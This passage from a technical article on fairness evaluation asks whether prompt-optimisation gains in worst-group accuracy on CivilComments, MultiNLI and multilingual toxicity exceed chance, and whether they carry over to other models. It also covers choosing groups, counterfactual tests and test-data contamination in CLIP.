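$$\Delta_{\max} = \max_{i} \Big[ \min_g \text{BA}_g(S_i) - \min_g \text{BA}_g(S_0) \Big]$$

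To estimate how much the best of *N* prompts would gain by luck alone, the chance baseline, Marchenko and Somov resampled the test examples 4,000 times. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gains, so that only noise remained, and recorded the largest value each time. The gains in the table are in percentage points:

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
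| **Groups** | 8 identities | 10 genres | 6 languages |
| **Alternative prompts** | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| **Worst group with the original prompt** | "White", 66.5% | "Verbatim", 83.8% | Amharic, 72.1% |
| **Best worst-group gain** | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| **Chance baseline** | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| **95th percentile of chance gains** | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| **Best gain on the initially worst group** | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

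Only the worst-group gain on MultiNLI is larger than chance could easily produce. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 would gain on average by chance alone.

The chance baseline for the worst group was 2.9 to 3.5 times the baseline for balanced accuracy on the whole test, mainly because each group contains only part of the test data. With ten equal groups, for example, the standard error for one group is about 3.2 times that for the whole test. When Marchenko and Somov divided the MultiNLI examples into ten random groups, the number of optimised prompts with a significant gain fell from 17 of 22 to none, though the predictions had not changed.

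The worst-group score can also understate a real improvement. One GEPA prompt raised accuracy on Amharic by 6.1 points, but German then became the worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. The improvement on Amharic was more than a change in strictness, since the prompt did 5.1 points better than the best strictness variant at a similar false-alarm rate.

Four optimised prompts produced significant gains on the initially worst group, two for Amharic and two for the "verbatim" genre. Marchenko and Somov ran all four unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy with the original prompt was about the same as Gemma's. On GPT-4o-mini, all four gains became losses, and both losses on "verbatim" were significant. On Qwen3-235B, three became losses, one of them significant, and the fourth gain disappeared. The significant losses suggest that the optimisers had fitted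 the prompts to Gemma's particular errors, because if the original gains had been luck, the prompts should have had little effect on another model.

Four prompts and two other models are a small sample, and stronger models may depend less on wording. Still, the result is a good reason to report each worst-group score with its model and prompt, and to repeat the test when either changes. The gains also don't show whether Gemma relied on a shortcut, since Amharic may be difficult only because Gemma learned from little Amharic text.

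### Choosing groups when the training data is unknown

If the pretraining data is public, as LAION is, an evaluator can use its captions to choose groups, since they can show which objects and settings often occur together. An evaluator who can't inspect the data needs another reason for choosing the groups, such as a failure seen in earlier use or the harm that errors would do to a particular group. Marchenko and Somov named Amharic as the likely worst language before collecting their data, which makes its low score more convincing than if they had picked it afterwards. If an evaluator finds groups by searching for a model's errors, the actual test needs new images.

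Any list of groups may omit an important one. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore propose choosing models with only some of the groups known, then testing them on every group. They also prove that any complete set of groups contains at least one for which, if group DRO omits it, either ERM is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group. An evaluator could similarly choose prompts on some groups and test them on others.

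To show that an attribute causes a gap, the evaluator should also change only that attribute, as in the counterfactual tests described earlier. For CounterAnimal, that would mean showing the same perched vulture against sky and against leaves. *Concept Regions Matter* introduces COVAR, a dataset of such controlled variants, and uses it to test 18 versions of CLIP. For a toxicity classifier, the evaluator could replace "Christian" with "Muslim" in the same comment. Using several prompt wordings helps separate the attribute's effect from a model's general tendency to answer "yes".

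Finally, the model may have seen the test data. Wang, Lin and colleagues note that CLIP's training data contains some earlier robustness benchmarks, on which CLIP looked more robust than ImageNet models. Such a leak can raise accuracy on rare combinations, so a high worst-group score would not show that the model can handle them. If the pretraining data is public, an evaluator can search it for copies and near-copies of the test images. For a closed model, an evaluator can instead collect new photographs of the same groups after the training cutoff and compare the scores. CounterAnimal's photographs were recent in 2024, but they have been public since then, so newer models may have trained on them.
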